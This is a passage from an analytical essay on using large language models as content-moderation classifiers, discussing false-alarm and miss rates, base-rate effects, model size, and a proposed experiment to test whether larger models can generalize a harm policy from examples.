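Training made a larger difference. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 84.8% of the harmless items, including a post about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. A version of the same size with extra training in reasoning flagged 16.5%, but its miss rate was 20.8%, compared with 7.7% for the original. Results also depend on the test. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), Llama 3.1 flagged only 5% to 6% of harmless comments, GPT-3.5 less than 2% and GPT-4 less than 1%. GPT-4, the stronger of the two OpenAI models, did better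 than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either.

### When harm is rare

When almost every message is harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 of a platform's 100,000 messages are harmful, and a model catches 90% of these while flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful messages and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the messages it flags are harmful. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, about 95% of the items the same model flagged would be harmful.

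| False-alarm rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful share of flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Hu gives a formula for comparing models in this situation. If π is the share of messages that are harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per message is

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

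With Hu's figures for the two Qwen models and π = 0.001, the larger model would catch about 17 more harmful messages than the smaller one and raise about 3,500 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Real messages would probably cause fewer false alarms than benchmark items, and a company could make either model flag fewer messages. A fair comparison would therefore count the harmful messages each model catches at the same false-alarm rate.

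The overall catch rate can also hide a model's failure to catch new kinds of harmful messages, which is the failure that matters most here. If five of the 100 harmful messages are of a new kind, a model could miss all five, catch 90 of the other 95, and still score 90%.

### The case for larger models

Someone could defend trusting larger models with safety labels without claiming that they abstract patterns from the in-context examples. On this view, the examples only need to trigger a concept of harm that a large model already learned in training, and that concept would also cover kinds of harm missing from the prompt.

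Much of the evidence fits this. The four models in Wang and Song's test reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on other posts) of 95.3% to 96.6% without any examples. Models have also improved on hard cases. On HateCheck posts that quote hate speech in order to condemn it, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports an error rate of 93.75% for Llama 3, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of Wang and Song's models, got 27 of 173 wrong, or about 16%. When Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 benchmark items according to each benchmark's own policy, their agreement with the existing labels had kappa values of 0.89 and 0.87. These results either compare newer models with older ones or make no comparison. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) does compare sizes within model families. In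 one setting, the larger model agreed more with people in 59 of 72 comparisons and less in 13. In another, it agreed more in 32 and less in 20.

The model also only has to be better than whatever the company would use instead, and people can check the answers it gives with low confidence. Hu found that setting aside the half of the items on which Qwen2.5 32B was least confident reduced its error rate from 13.6% to 4.4%. This won't work for every model, since MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of its mistakes in Wang and Song's test.

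This is a good argument for using a larger or newer model on familiar harms under an ordinary policy, but a weaker one for trusting it with new kinds of harm, because the argument relies on the model's existing idea of harm. A written definition may not fill a gap in that idea, such as Hy4's gap on hatred of women. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that adding detail to a policy left 95% to 96% of two models' decisions on random posts unchanged, though most of those posts may be easy cases.

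### A test that would support the conclusion

To show that larger models can extend a harm policy from a few examples, an experiment would need a policy that differs from the usual idea of harm. Researchers have run similar experiments on political texts. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), for instance, describes tests that swap category names or replace them with uninformative ones. These tests check whether a model follows a definition, but not whether it can generalize from examples to a kind of case they don't cover.

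A suitable policy might come from a forum for people who have left abusive partners, which removes any post that could reveal where a member lives, even a friendly one, and leaves ordinary insults to another filter. The prompt would use the labels "foo" and "bar" and give no instruction. Some of its examples would reveal members' homes through addresses and street names, and others would be harmless posts to keep. The test posts would include a kind of disclosure that the examples leave out, such as a member's daily routine.

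| Test post | Intended rule | Looking for street names | Usual idea of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely to see you at the school gate by the lighthouse again!" | remove | keep | keep |
| "The best detective stories are set on Baker Street." | keep | remove | keep |
| "You are an idiot and everyone here knows it." | keep | keep | remove |

The models should come from one family, with the same training data and several sizes. Raters who have read the full policy should agree on the labels for the test posts beforehand. The researchers would set every model to the same false-alarm rate and measure how many posts of the missing kind each one caught. They would also run one control with the example labels shuffled and another that gives each test post the most common label among the examples most similar to it.

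The conclusion would have good support if larger models caught more of the missing kind than smaller ones, beat both controls, and didn't start removing insults or mentions of Baker Street. The result would have to hold for several policies, since a single policy might happen to match something in the training data. The experiment would also need many harmless posts. If a model raised no false alarms on 3,000 of them, we could be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. At that rate, roughly half the messages flagged in the earlier example would be harmful.
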